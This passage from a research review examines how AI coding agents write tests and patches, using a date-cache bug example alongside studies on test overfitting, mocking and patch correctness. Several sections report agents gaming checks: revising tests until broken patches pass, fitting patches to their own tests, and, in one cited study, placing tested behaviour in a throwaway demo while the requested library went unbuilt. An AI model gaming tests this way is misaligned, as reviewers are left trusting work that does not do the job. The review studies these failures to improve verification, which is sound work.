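| Issue resolved by the official tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Reporting the replay result cut inadequate closures by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9, p = 0.0029). The share of runs with at least one check that failed on the original code rose by 7.4 points. Seventeen runs were lost to technical failures, but even with all of them counted against the feedback, inadequate closures fell by 5.0 points.

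Before the experiment, Xu and Wu set 10 points as the smallest effect that would interest them, because they reasoned that an effect of this size would change which of an agent's patches a project would accept. The estimate is below 10 points, although the interval includes that value. The feedback very probably helped, but it is uncertain whether it helped enough to matter.

The resolution rate was only 0.5 points higher than with the reminder, with an interval from 3.7 points worse to 4.7 points better. The agents wrote more informative tests without fixing noticeably more bugs. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they gave an agent better reproduction tests. A reviewer might still benefit from a patch that comes with a test that failed before the patch was applied, but Xu and Wu didn't study reviewers. Their measure of a run's evidence also counts candidate-specific checks,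 so some of the improvement could be tests that would reject other correct fixes.

Replaying the checks for this feedback took a median of 11 seconds per run, about 3 percent of the running time. Compared with no message, the feedback reduced inadequate closures by 10.5 points. Xu and Wu attribute roughly a third of this reduction to the reminder alone, but the reminder's estimated effect of 3.2 points could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

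Two smaller replications on 20 of the tasks gave weaker results. In one, the agent had to submit a plan before starting and complete a verification phase before finishing. With this structure and no messages, 8.3 percent of runs ended in inadequate closures, compared with 18.9 percent for the same tasks in the main experiment. That left little room for improvement, and the replay result reduced inadequate closures by only 3.1 points compared with the reminder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A compulsory verification phase may be at least as useful as the feedback, although the experiment wasn't designed to compare them.

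The other replication used a second OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra. Without messages, 40.5 percent of its runs ended in inadequate closure. The reminder lowered this by 7.5 points. The replay result had no detectable added effect: it came out 2.5 points worse than the reminder, with an interval from 16 points better to 21 points worse. On this evidence, it makes sense to try the reminder first because it needs no extra machinery, but there is little reason to expect much from either message with a new model.

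The study tested two models from one company, using only tasks from collections of Python projects. It also measures only from the agent's first edit to the code onward, so an agent that reproduced the bug before editing and never repeated that check would get no credit. The study may therefore overstate how often agents lack good evidence.

The roles also depend on the reference patch. If the developer's fix was incomplete, a good test can fail on it and be labelled candidate-specific. Conversely, the Django flush test would count as gold-aligned for Qwen's patch, although that patch leaves `flush()` broken. Gao proves that no rule based only on the three results can tell this patch from Devstral's correct one, because the results are identical for both. Gao doesn't think this refutes Xu and Wu's method, which also records the commands and their context.

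### What agents' tests look like

A reviewer who can't replay a test can at least read its assertions. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified the test code in 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in public projects. A program combined each pull request's changes to a test file into one set, giving 86,156 sets, and searched the added lines for known patterns.

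Banik and colleagues classed 80.2 percent of the sets as weak. A weak set adds no assertion, or only checks that something exists, that a condition is true, that the code called some function, or that the output matches a stored copy. A strong set compares values, or checks for an error, a type or the presence of an item.

That number overstates the problem, because a change that adds a few lines to an existing test file may rely on assertions already in the file, which the program didn't examine. The figures for newly created files are more reliable. The share of those with strong assertions ranged from 18 percent for OpenAI's Codex to 67 percent for Claude Code. Codex accounted for 65 percent of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects one agent. All the data are from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's agents may do better.

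The study didn't compare agents with people, but *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared assertions written by both and didn't find the large gap its authors had expected. Weak assertions may be a common habit of programmers that agents have picked up.

More importantly, the form of an assertion doesn't show whether a test is empty. By these definitions, only one of the five empty tests above would count as weak: H, which has no assertion. The other four would count as strong, because F checks a type, G and I look for an item, and J compares values. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that an equality check may be checking the wrong property. An automatic search for missing assertions is a reasonable first filter, but it would miss most of the problems described here.

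In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, in 2,168 projects with configuration files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of agent commits added a mock, compared with 26 percent of other commits.

Projects differ in how much they mock, so the fairer comparison is within each project. In 179 projects with heavy agent use, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for everyone else, a small effect. In 282 projects with lighter use, the shares were 27 and 24 percent, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible. The comparison group may include people who used an agent without recording it in the commit.

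The researchers found mocks by looking for names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". A hand check of 100 commits confirmed 94. This method can't show whether a mock replaced a remote web service or the function under repair. So the study gives some evidence that agents mock more often than people do, but doesn't establish that they mock too much.

### When mocks and narrow assertions are right

A mock makes a test fast and repeatable when the real code depends on a web service, a database or a physical device. The home automation project Home Assistant instructs coding agents to mock external services. The browser-use project forbids mocking anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits in browser-use that added mocks, and two of them seemed to break this rule.

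For a test of a diagnosis, the mock should leave the suspected mechanism alone. In the date bug, the mechanism is in the cache, so replacing `write_out` is acceptable if `format_date` and its cache stay real:

```python
def test_k_cache_with_simple_writer(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(reports, "write_out", lambda d, locale: locale)
    d = date(2026, 3, 14)
    format_date(d, "fr")
    assert format_date(d, "en") == "en"
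```

The stand-in returns the locale code instead of a written date. On the original code, the second call returns "fr" from the cache and the test fails. The test passes if the key is corrected or the cache is removed.

Unlike test B, this test also counts against the stuck-language diagnosis. If that diagnosis were correct, the test would pass on the original code once a mock had replaced `write_out`. With the mock, the test machine also doesn't need French language data. However, the test depends on a function called `write_out`, so a correct patch that renamed the function would break the test.

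Mocks can also make a test fail when it shouldn't. In a task from the test framework pytest, Filippelli and colleagues found a generated test whose mock didn't behave like Python's real input and output objects. A mock has to copy the behaviour the rest of the code relies on, and somebody has to update it when the real code changes.

A narrow assertion can likewise be right when the requirement is narrow. *CodeMidas* (2026), a system that builds programming tasks for training agents, uses exact expected values only where the task description determines them. If the description requires a certain type of error but not its wording, the test checks only the type. A model then checks whether each assertion requires anything the description doesn't support, such as exact wording, the order of results or the program's internal structure. In the date bug example, this review should remove test C's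 check for a particular cache key.

A test for a crash may need no assertion, because calling the function with the input that used to crash it fails before the patch and passes afterwards. Banik and colleagues note that their program doesn't count such tests as having an oracle, although the crash serves as one. It's a weak oracle, though, because a patch can stop the crash and still reject a legal call, as in the PHP example. The test should therefore also check what a legal call returns.

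## When one agent writes the diagnosis, the test and the patch

A test is a poor check on a patch when both rest on the same misunderstanding, even if the test runs the real code, compares exact values and fails on the original version. The risk of this is greatest when one agent writes the diagnosis, the test and the patch.

### One misreading

The English user complained about French dates although the account language is English. Suppose an agent takes this to mean that the user recently switched the account from French to English. It finds the cache, notices that the program's `change_language` function doesn't empty it, and gives that as the diagnosis. Then it writes a test:

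```python
def test_l_after_language_change():
    user = User(locale="fr")
    render_report(report, user)
    change_language(user, "en")
    assert "14 March 2026" in render_report(report, user)
```

The patch adds one line to the function:

```python
def change_language(user, locale):
    user.locale = locale
    cache.clear()
```

Test L fails on the original code with French text, as the diagnosis predicts, and passes after the patch. It uses no mock, and its expected value comes from the requirement. It also passes with both correct patches, so a benchmark would count it as reproducing the bug. But the English user saw French dates because a French user had opened the page first, not because the English user had changed language. The patch doesn't fix this, so the English user will see French dates again the next time it happens.

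If an agent bases its diagnosis, test and patch on the same wrong guess, the three will agree with each other. A reviewer who treats them as three pieces of evidence counts that guess three times.

How much a pass should change a reviewer's mind depends on how often wrong patches pass:

```
odds that the patch is right, after a pass
    = odds before the test × P(pass | right patch) / P(pass | wrong patch)
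```

Suppose 60 percent of an agent's patches are right, and right patches pass the test 90 percent of the time. If wrong patches pass 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that a patch is right from 60 to 87 percent. If the agent's tests are based on the same misreadings as its patches, so that wrong patches pass 80 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 63 percent.

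### Where the dependence comes from

| Source of dependence | Example with the date bug | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the patch rest on one reading of the report | The agent assumes a change of language and writes test L and its patch | Somebody else writes a test from the report without seeing the agent's explanation |
| The patch writer sees the test | An agent edits until test A passes and stops at the symptom patch | The patch writer gets neither the test nor its results until the patch is final |
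| The test writer sees the patch | An agent knows that its patch empties the cache and writes test D | The test writer works before the patch exists or has no access to it |

Each remedy addresses one source of dependence between the test and the patch but leaves the others in place. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding a test until the patch is final separates the two procedurally, but a test from the same model may still share the patch's interpretation of the issue. Writing the test first keeps details of the patch out of the test, but an agent working alone then sees the test while it writes the patch.

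A test derived from the diagnosis can't be fully independent, because its writer has to know the diagnosis. The writer can still work without seeing the patch and take the expected value from the requirement. It also helps if somebody who hasn't read the diagnosis writes a separate test from the issue. That person might picture two users instead of one who changes language, and write test A, which fails with the agent's patch to `change_language`.

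### Tests written after faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured what happens when a model writes tests after writing faulty code. They had five models each write ten solutions per task for short Python tasks from three public collections. They kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, then dropped any that failed more than half of the collection's own tests. For each task, they chose the remaining solution that failed the fewest tests.

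The model then wrote tests for its own faulty solution. In one condition, it continued the conversation in which it had produced the code. In another, it started a new conversation and saw only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the collection's reference solution. Tests from the new conversation detected about 25 percent of the faults, and tests from the continued one about 14 percent.

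The researchers also tried a new conversation that contained both the description and the faulty code. For every model, the description alone worked better than either alternative, and all ten differences were statistically significant:

| Model | Lead over the continued conversation | Lead over description plus code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 points | 9.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 points | 15.2 points |
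| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 points | 18.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 points | 12.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 points | 10.7 points |

Once a model saw the code, the description made little difference, and tests written from the code alone detected only 1.9 points fewer faults than tests written from both. Asking the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question its own tests didn't close the gap. On one of the collections, even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the full description with the code.

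The expected values probably explain the difference. The number of tests doesn't, and neither does the share of the code that they ran. The researchers also counted how often a test triggered the fault, meaning that the faulty and reference solutions gave different outputs for the test's input. A test that triggers a fault without detecting it has the wrong expected value. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more.

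Even the separately written tests missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to catch. The tests also came from the same model that had made the mistake, and it can misread the task again in a new conversation. The experiment didn't include tests by a different model, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from repeated misreading.

These were also small, self-contained tasks. A repair agent can run its test on the existing program, but that doesn't guard against a wrong expected answer copied from its own patch. The original code will usually give a different answer, so the test fails before the patch and passes after it. This may be one reason why 26.9 percent of such checks in Xu and Wu's study rejected the reference patch.

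### Google's experiment with the order of writing

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) compares different orders of writing the test and the patch. It uses 120 bugs, across six programming languages, that people at Google reported between May and September 2025. Google's repair agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 20 attempts at each bug under each of five instructions: write only a patch, write only a test, write the test first, write the patch first, or write both in any order.

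The researchers called a patch plausible if it passed the developer's own reproduction test, and a generated test plausible if it failed on the buggy code and passed with the reference patch. When the agent wrote both, it found a plausible patch for about as many bugs as when it wrote only a patch, and a plausible test for about as many as when it wrote only a test. Free order did best at producing both in the same attempt. It also found plausible patches for eight bugs that the patch-only agent missed, while the patch-only agent found them for four that free order missed. For nearly all of these bugs, only one of 20 attempts succeeded, so the difference could easily be chance.

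The agent tended to write the patch first when it was free to choose the order. Among attempts that edited any file, it edited a test first in 79 percent when instructed to do so, 4 percent when instructed to write the patch first, and 25 percent when free to choose.

Newer data from 18 models show a similar habit. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), which draws partly on *SWE-bench Verified* patches, examined when agents wrote the tests in 5,439 patches. In 52.0 percent, the agent made the last code edit needed for the fix before it wrote any of the tests that remained in the patch. In another 31.3 percent, it wrote those tests in the same step as that edit. Only 8.7 percent of the runs recorded a test that failed before the fix and passed after it.

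Google's results also show how much an agent's own test reveals about its patch. The percentages below are the shares of patches that passed the developer's test:

| Patches included | Free order | Test first | Patch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| The agent's test failed on the original code and passed on its patch | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| The same, and a model judged the failure relevant to the bug | 45% | 50% | 45% |
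| The agent's test was fail-to-pass with the reference patch | 77% | 70% | 82% |

So a pass on the agent's own test is evidence for the patch. With free order, the published precision and recall imply that such a pass accompanied 41 percent of the plausible patches and about 11 percent of the others, which multiplies the odds in the formula above by about 3.6. But more than half of the patches that passed their own tests failed the developer's tests. The comparison may also overstate the tests' value, because the first row includes attempts that ran out of steps, and some of the increase may come from leaving those out.

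The order made a modest difference. The agent that wrote the patch first produced a test that agreed with its patch for the most bugs, but the patches in those pairs were plausible slightly less often than when the agent wrote the test first. This fits the idea that an agent can easily write a test for a patch it already has. Still, the gap is only five percentage points, and the researchers don't report whether it is statistically significant.

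### A reviewer that runs the test on the original code

Google's system rejects a patch if the agent's own test doesn't meet the fail-to-pass rule. This would stop empty tests such as F, G and H, but not test L. The optional step in which a model judges the failure raised the share of plausible patches by only one or two percentage points.

Google's developers had asked for tests alongside the agent's patches because tests made them more confident in a fix. But accepting only patches with tests would be a poor way to filter them. When Cheng and colleagues added that rule to the system's other checks, the share of selected patches that were plausible rose from 30 to 32 percent. Recall, the share of fixable bugs for which the system selected a plausible patch, fell from 81 to 54 percent.

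The researchers also read 63 failed attempts. In some, the agent had fitted the patch to its own test, and the patch failed the developer's test because it missed cases or rested on a wrong diagnosis. In others, the agent had fitted the test to a faulty patch and stopped looking once the test passed. Some agents revised tests until a broken patch passed, and some abandoned a correct patch because of an unrelated test error. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 63 attempts had these problems. The most common failure was that the patch contained no test, usually because the agent had deleted it as a temporary file.

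### Patches fitted to generated tests

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how much newer repair systems show the test overfitting that the 2015 audits had found in GenProg's patches. It took patches from Agentless and tests from the team's own e-Otter++ for the 449 issues in TDD-Bench Verified. Each patch and its test came from the same model. The study then ran the official tests and a set of the project's existing tests on the patches that had passed the generated test.

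They also tried to improve the patches that had failed it. In each round, a model looked at the test results and chose whether to change the code or the test. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds and kept a change if it raised this score:

```
score = 1/3 if the test fails on the original code
      + 1/3 if the test passes on the patched code
      + 1/3 × share of the changed lines that the test runs
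```

The score does not depend on what the issue asks for, so a wrong patch and a test that shares its mistake can get full marks.

| Model and stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the official or existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
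| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Refinement got 22 more Claude patches past the generated test, but 14 of them were wrong. Of the eight that were right, one had already been right before refinement. Refinement also broke two other patches that had been right, so the net gain was five resolved issues.

In one case, Django's admin pages displayed JSON values in Python's notation, with single quotes. The generated test checked one ordinary value. The refined patch converted values with `json.dumps` and displayed the placeholder for an empty field if the conversion failed. The official tests included a value that can't be converted, which Django should display in Python's notation. With the refined patch, that field would look empty to a user even though it contained data.

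The obvious remedy is to hide the test from the model that writes the patch. Ahmed and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the model learned only whether the test had passed, along with hints such as a suspected line of code. In the other, it got no hints either:

| What the model saw during refinement | Claude: wrong patches among those that newly passed | GPT-4o: wrong patches among those that newly passed |
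|---|---|---|
| The test and the hints | 14 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| Pass or fail, and the hints | 13 of 18 | 12 of 17 |
| Pass or fail only | 8 of 14 | 11 of 16 |

The numbers are too small to rank the three versions, but hiding the test didn't solve the problem. A model that learns the result after every attempt can keep changing the patch until it passes. A test is an independent check only if the team withholds both the test and its results from the model until the patch is final.

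The experiment covers only one refinement loop, and the researchers didn't work out whether the patch or the test was at fault in each case, so it doesn't show that using tests during repair always makes patches worse. Before refinement, the test results also helped distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. The paper reports that Claude had resolved 229 issues at that point, which implies that 78 percent of the patches that passed the generated test were correct, compared with 23 percent of those that failed it.

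Patches can also satisfy visible tests without doing the requested work. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a software library. When they could use the tests, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing.

### Newer measurements

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are old models, and more recent studies measure related but not identical problems. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs to check whether the patch was correct when the agent first saw its chosen tests pass. Most of these tests came from the project itself. In 125 of 414 runs (30 percent), the patch failed the hidden tests at that moment. The true share may be slightly lower, because the team later found that its scoring had missed some edits.

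Extra checking by the same agent did very little to find its mistakes. Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the study, ran 18 more commands on average after its first pass, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. By the end of the 414 runs, only 3 of the 125 wrong patches had become right, and 11 of the 289 right ones had become wrong.

The strongest current models also overlook their own errors. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on extending software features in several stages without feedback from the hidden tests. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents were developing features and rarely retested earlier stages, so the figure doesn't show how often a test written from a diagnosis would miss a bad patch.

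### What shared work saves

There are good reasons to let one agent write the diagnosis, the test and the patch. To write either the test or the patch, the agent has to find the relevant code and work out how the bug happens. At Google, writing both took about as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as writing only the test, and the agent didn't find fewer plausible patches. Imperfect tests may also be useful during repair. *REAgent* (2026) concludes that its generated tests improve issue resolution, although only 23 to 46 percent of them were correct on average, depending on the model and benchmark.

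Whether an agent writes tests may matter less than one would expect. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6 percent of the issues and resolved 74.4 percent, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4 percent and resolved 71.8 percent.

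The researchers then changed the instructions for four models:

| Model | New instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write at least one test file | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write at least one test file | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The tests may still have been useful, since Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The models also didn't always follow the instruction, which changed whether Gemini wrote a test file on only 36.8 percent of the issues. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or short checks from the command line.

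Many of the test files weren't tests in the sense used here. For each issue, Claude Opus 4.5's files contained about 20 statements that printed a value and only about five assertions. A printed value can help an agent explore the program, but the agent has to judge whether the value is right, and may do so based on the same misunderstanding that produced the patch.

Chen and colleagues measured whether writing tests changes how many issues an agent resolves. The small differences in the table suggest that a team shouldn't expect an agent to catch its own mistakes just because the prompt requires a test. They don't count against using a test to help a reviewer decide whether a finished patch is right, because a test that runs only after the patch is final can't improve the patch.

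In the same study, Kimi used 49 percent fewer input tokens per issue without new test files, although it may also have resolved slightly fewer issues. A team that wants a check on the final patch might do better to use some of those tokens on a second model that writes a test without seeing the first agent's patch.

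## Measuring and improving a test's power to tell right patches from wrong ones

To find out how accurately a test classifies unlabelled patches, researchers have to run it on many patches, including wrong ones that look convincing and right ones that look nothing like the developer's fix.

### A benchmark with 82,579 patches

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *SWEPATCHTEST*, starting with 1,144 tasks from three existing collections. A language model scored each task's official tests for weak assertions and dependence on the reference patch, and people reviewed the results, which left 849 tasks. The team then dropped 230 because existing generators reliably wrote fail-to-pass tests for them. The remaining 619 tasks, in ten programming languages, are therefore harder than average.

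For each task, the researchers collected patches from coding agents running 23 models and ran the official tests on them. They classed patches that passed as correct and those that failed as incorrect. After removing near-copies, they had 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches, or about 45 and 89 per task.

A generator submits a set of tests T for each task. As before, R is the original code, X is the reference patch, and a run ends in F (fail) or P (pass). The scoring program calculates four numbers:

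```
g = 1 if exec(T, R) = F and exec(T, R ∘ X) = P, otherwise 0
c = correct patches p with exec(T, R ∘ p) = P  /  all correct patches
w = incorrect patches p with exec(T, R ∘ p) = F  /  all incorrect patches
j = 1 if g = 1, c = 1 and w = 1, otherwise 0
```

The first number, g, applies the fail-to-pass rule. The others are the share of correct patches that the tests accept (c), the share of incorrect patches that they reject (w), and whether they get everything right on that task (j). The published rates are averages over the 619 tasks. A run that times out or gives no usable result counts as neither a pass nor a failure, so it can lower c and w but never raise them.

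The date bug shows why all four are needed. Suppose the reference patch corrects the cache key. The pool of correct patches contains one that deletes the cache and one that gives each locale a cache of its own. The pool of incorrect patches contains the symptom patch that empties the cache when the report page loads, the patch that makes English requests bypass the cache, and the patch that adds a helper function without using it. Here is one more test, which again starts with an empty cache:

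```python
def test_m_three_locales():
    d = date(2026, 3, 14)
    assert format_date(d, "fr") == "14 mars 2026"
    assert format_date(d, "de") == "14. März 2026"
    assert format_date(d, "en") == "14 March 2026"
```

| Test | Fail-to-pass with the reference patch | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report page in two languages | yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | no |
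| B: `format_date` in two locales | yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | no |
| C: key has date and locale | yes | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | no |
| M: `format_date` in three locales | yes | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | yes |

Test M is clearly the best of the four, but its perfect result depends on which patches are in the pools. A patch that stores dates by language and ignores the region would pass test M and still show an American date to a British user.

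### Results for current models

| Model | Reference patch recognised | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 50.20% | 88.57% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 62.19% | 83.74% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 66.76% | 85.91% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 40.64% | 80.24% | 5.98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.03% | 49.36% | 82.53% | 4.52% |

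GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest joint rate, 9.21 percent (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5 percent), though its lead over the two Claude models in the table could be due to chance. Its tests recognised the reference patch on 367 tasks but classified every patch correctly on only 57.

The joint rate is a harsh measure because each task has 133 patches on average, and misjudging one patch fails the whole task. The average rates are more useful to a reviewer checking a single patch, but a high rejection rate can partly reflect bad tests, since a test that fails on every version of the code rejects all the incorrect patches. On the tasks from DeepSWE, one of the three collections, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 96.8 percent of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34.3 percent of the correct ones. On the tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, they rejected 82.6 percent of the incorrect patches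 and accepted 79.2 percent of the correct ones.

One Multilingual task concerns the web server Caddy, whose `default_bind` option sets the network addresses it listens on. If a user lists several, Caddy fails on the second address while reading its configuration, and the server doesn't start. The fix has to accept several addresses and still let individual sites override them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's test for this bug fails on the original code and passes with the reference patch. However, it ignores the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepts a patch from the incorrect pool. It also requires an error if `default_bind` has no address, so it rejects a patch from the correct pool. Over the whole task, it accepted 49.1 percent of the correct patches and rejected 66.2 percent of the incorrect ones.

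The issue specifies neither the order nor the error. Requiring the error is plainly a fault in the test. Ignoring the order is less clearly a fault, because the official tests may be too strict in requiring a particular one.

### How much a pass is worth

Lu and colleagues provide the rates needed to estimate the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is right. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accept 50.20 percent of correct patches and reject 88.57 percent of incorrect ones, so at most 11.43 percent of incorrect patches pass:

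```
factor for a pass    = 0.5020 / (1 − 0.8857) = 0.5020 / 0.1143 ≈ 4.4
factor for a failure = (1 − 0.5020) / 0.8857 = 0.4980 / 0.8857 ≈ 0.56
```

If the patch was as likely to be right as wrong before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is right from 50 percent to about 81 percent (4.4 / 5.4). The factor of 4.4 is a minimum and 0.56 is a maximum, because some of the 11.43 percent may be runs without a usable result.

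| Tests written by | Factor for a pass | 50 percent becomes | Factor for a failure | 50 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 4.4 | at least 81% | at most 0.56 | at most 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | at least 4.7 | at least 83% | at most 0.39 | at most 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | at least 3.0 | at least 75% | at most 0.32 | at most 24% |

Claude Opus 4.8's tests accept 76.47 percent of the correct patches and reject 74.12 percent of the incorrect ones. They reject fewer correct patches than GPT-5.6 Sol's tests do, so a failure is stronger evidence that a patch is wrong, though a pass is weaker evidence that it is right.

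The chance that a patch is right after testing depends as much on how often the agent's patches are right to begin with as on the test. If 75 percent are right, a patch that passes a GPT-5.6 Sol test has about a 93 percent chance of being right, while one that fails may still have a 63 percent chance. A team that discarded every failing patch could then lose mostly good ones, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they filtered the patches of strong repair systems. If only 20 percent of the patches are right, one that passes has about a 52 percent chance of being right.

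These factors are rough guides. They are averages over hard tasks, and a single test can fall well below them. By the same calculation, a pass on the Caddy test has a factor of only about 1.5. The averages also include tests that passed on the original code. A team would discard those tests before looking at any patch, so the remaining ones are probably somewhat better. But an agent usually runs some checks of its own before submitting a patch, and the wrong patches that pass those checks may be harder to catch than the ones in the pool.

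Two passes multiply the odds by 4.4 twice only if the tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if the same model wrote both.

### What "correct" means in these figures

All of these calculations count a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. Someone checking a diagnosis wants to know whether the patch removed the mechanism, and a patch can do one without the other.

Suppose the official test for the date bug were test A. The symptom patch and the English bypass both pass it, so both would count as correct. Test A would then get a perfect score by accepting all four correct patches and rejecting the one remaining incorrect patch. Test M, the better test, would accept only two of the four and score lower because it rejects the patches that leave the fault in place.

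Lu and colleagues tried to avoid this by screening out tasks with weak official tests, but they acknowledge that their labels don't guarantee correctness. Other studies suggest that official tests let many doubtful patches through. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that SWE-bench's scoring skipped test files that the developers hadn't modified, which inflated the results. It also introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests that expose differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the reference patch.

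A patch can behave differently from another without being wrong. If the date function receives a locale that doesn't exist, one patch might raise an error and another might fall back to English, and the bug report doesn't specify which is right. Wu and colleagues point out that the PatchDiff study therefore added a manual review in which reviewers could label a patch as uncertain. A benchmark that labels every patch "correct" or "incorrect" can't represent such cases.

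In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would accept AI-written patches. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of those. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the official tests.

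The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because they disliked its style. A patch rejected only for its style may still have removed the mechanism, so that half is not an estimate of how many patches were symptom patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would.

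The opposite error, rejecting a valid patch, seems to be rarer. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the official tests. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. In this small sample, the label "incorrect" is more trustworthy than "correct".

### Running the test on a deliberate symptom patch

Running a test on the original code catches tests that detect nothing, and writing one test per requirement catches some omissions. Neither step shows that test A accepts a symptom patch. The simplest way to find out is to write a symptom patch on purpose and check whether the test fails on it, as it should.

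To write this control, someone uses the diagnosis to make an edit that hides the reported behaviour but leaves the stated fault alone. For the date bug, the edit could make the page empty the cache before loading. The test should still fail with this edit in place. Test B does, but Test A passes, so its writer should move it closer to the fault or make it call the function from a second place.

Whoever writes the control should also name a case in which it still goes wrong, such as the nightly e-mail job. Without such a case, the edit might be a legitimate fix. The case is often worth turning into its own test.

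One control rules out only one shortcut, and test B would still accept the English bypass. Two or three controls that hide the behaviour in different places would be better. Ideally, a different model or a person would write them, because an agent that has already written the test can choose a control that the test is sure to reject.

This procedure can improve the test without improving the diagnosis. Test L rests on the false claim that `change_language` should empty the cache. A matching control might empty the cache only when somebody switches to English. Test L accepts that control, so its writer would add a switch from French to German to make the test reject it. The revised test would check more thoroughly that `change_language` empties the cache, but that mechanism had nothing to do with the complaint.

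No published experiment seems to measure how much symptom-patch controls help with tests written from a diagnosis, or how much the next two steps do (running the test on alternative correct patches and undoing parts of a patch). All three follow from the logic of the check and are easy to try.

### Running it on different correct patches

A patch-specific test like C will look excellent if it is checked only against controls that should fail, so a test also needs controls that should pass. For the date bug, these could be patches that correct the key, use a separate cache for each locale, or remove the cache.

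The alternative patches should differ in substance. Lu and colleagues describe two correct patches for a bug in the database Redis, where a script could turn a large whole number into scientific notation that a Redis command didn't accept. One patch changes how the scripting code formats the number, and the other changes a condition in a separate number-conversion library. They share almost no text. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both, while a test that requires a call to a particular helper function could accept only one.

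A supposedly correct alternative patch can be wrong, and loosening a test to accept a wrong patch makes the test worse. So when a test rejects an alternative, the writer should check whether a requirement supports the failed assertion before changing the test. If one does, the alternative patch is wrong.

### Undoing parts of the patch

An agent's patch often changes several things at once. Running the test with one part of the patch undone shows whether the test depends on that part. Running it on the original code is the extreme case, where every part is undone.

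The earlier patch that corrects the cache key and also resets the language before each date still passes test B without the reset, but fails it without the change to the key. This is evidence against the stuck-language diagnosis and suggests that the reset is unnecessary.

In the Django task with the escaped Chinese characters, undoing a correct patch's change to the read-only page would reveal that the generated test doesn't check that page, because the test would still pass. Gao ran this kind of experiment by deleting the `flush()` call.

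If the test still passes when part of the patch is undone, that part may be unnecessary or the test may be too narrow. It can also pass because another part is enough on its own. If a patch both corrects the key and empties the cache on the page, test A passes with either change alone, so the reviewer has to undo both to see it fail. Some parts can't be undone separately because the remaining code won't run.

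### Ranking tests on trial patches

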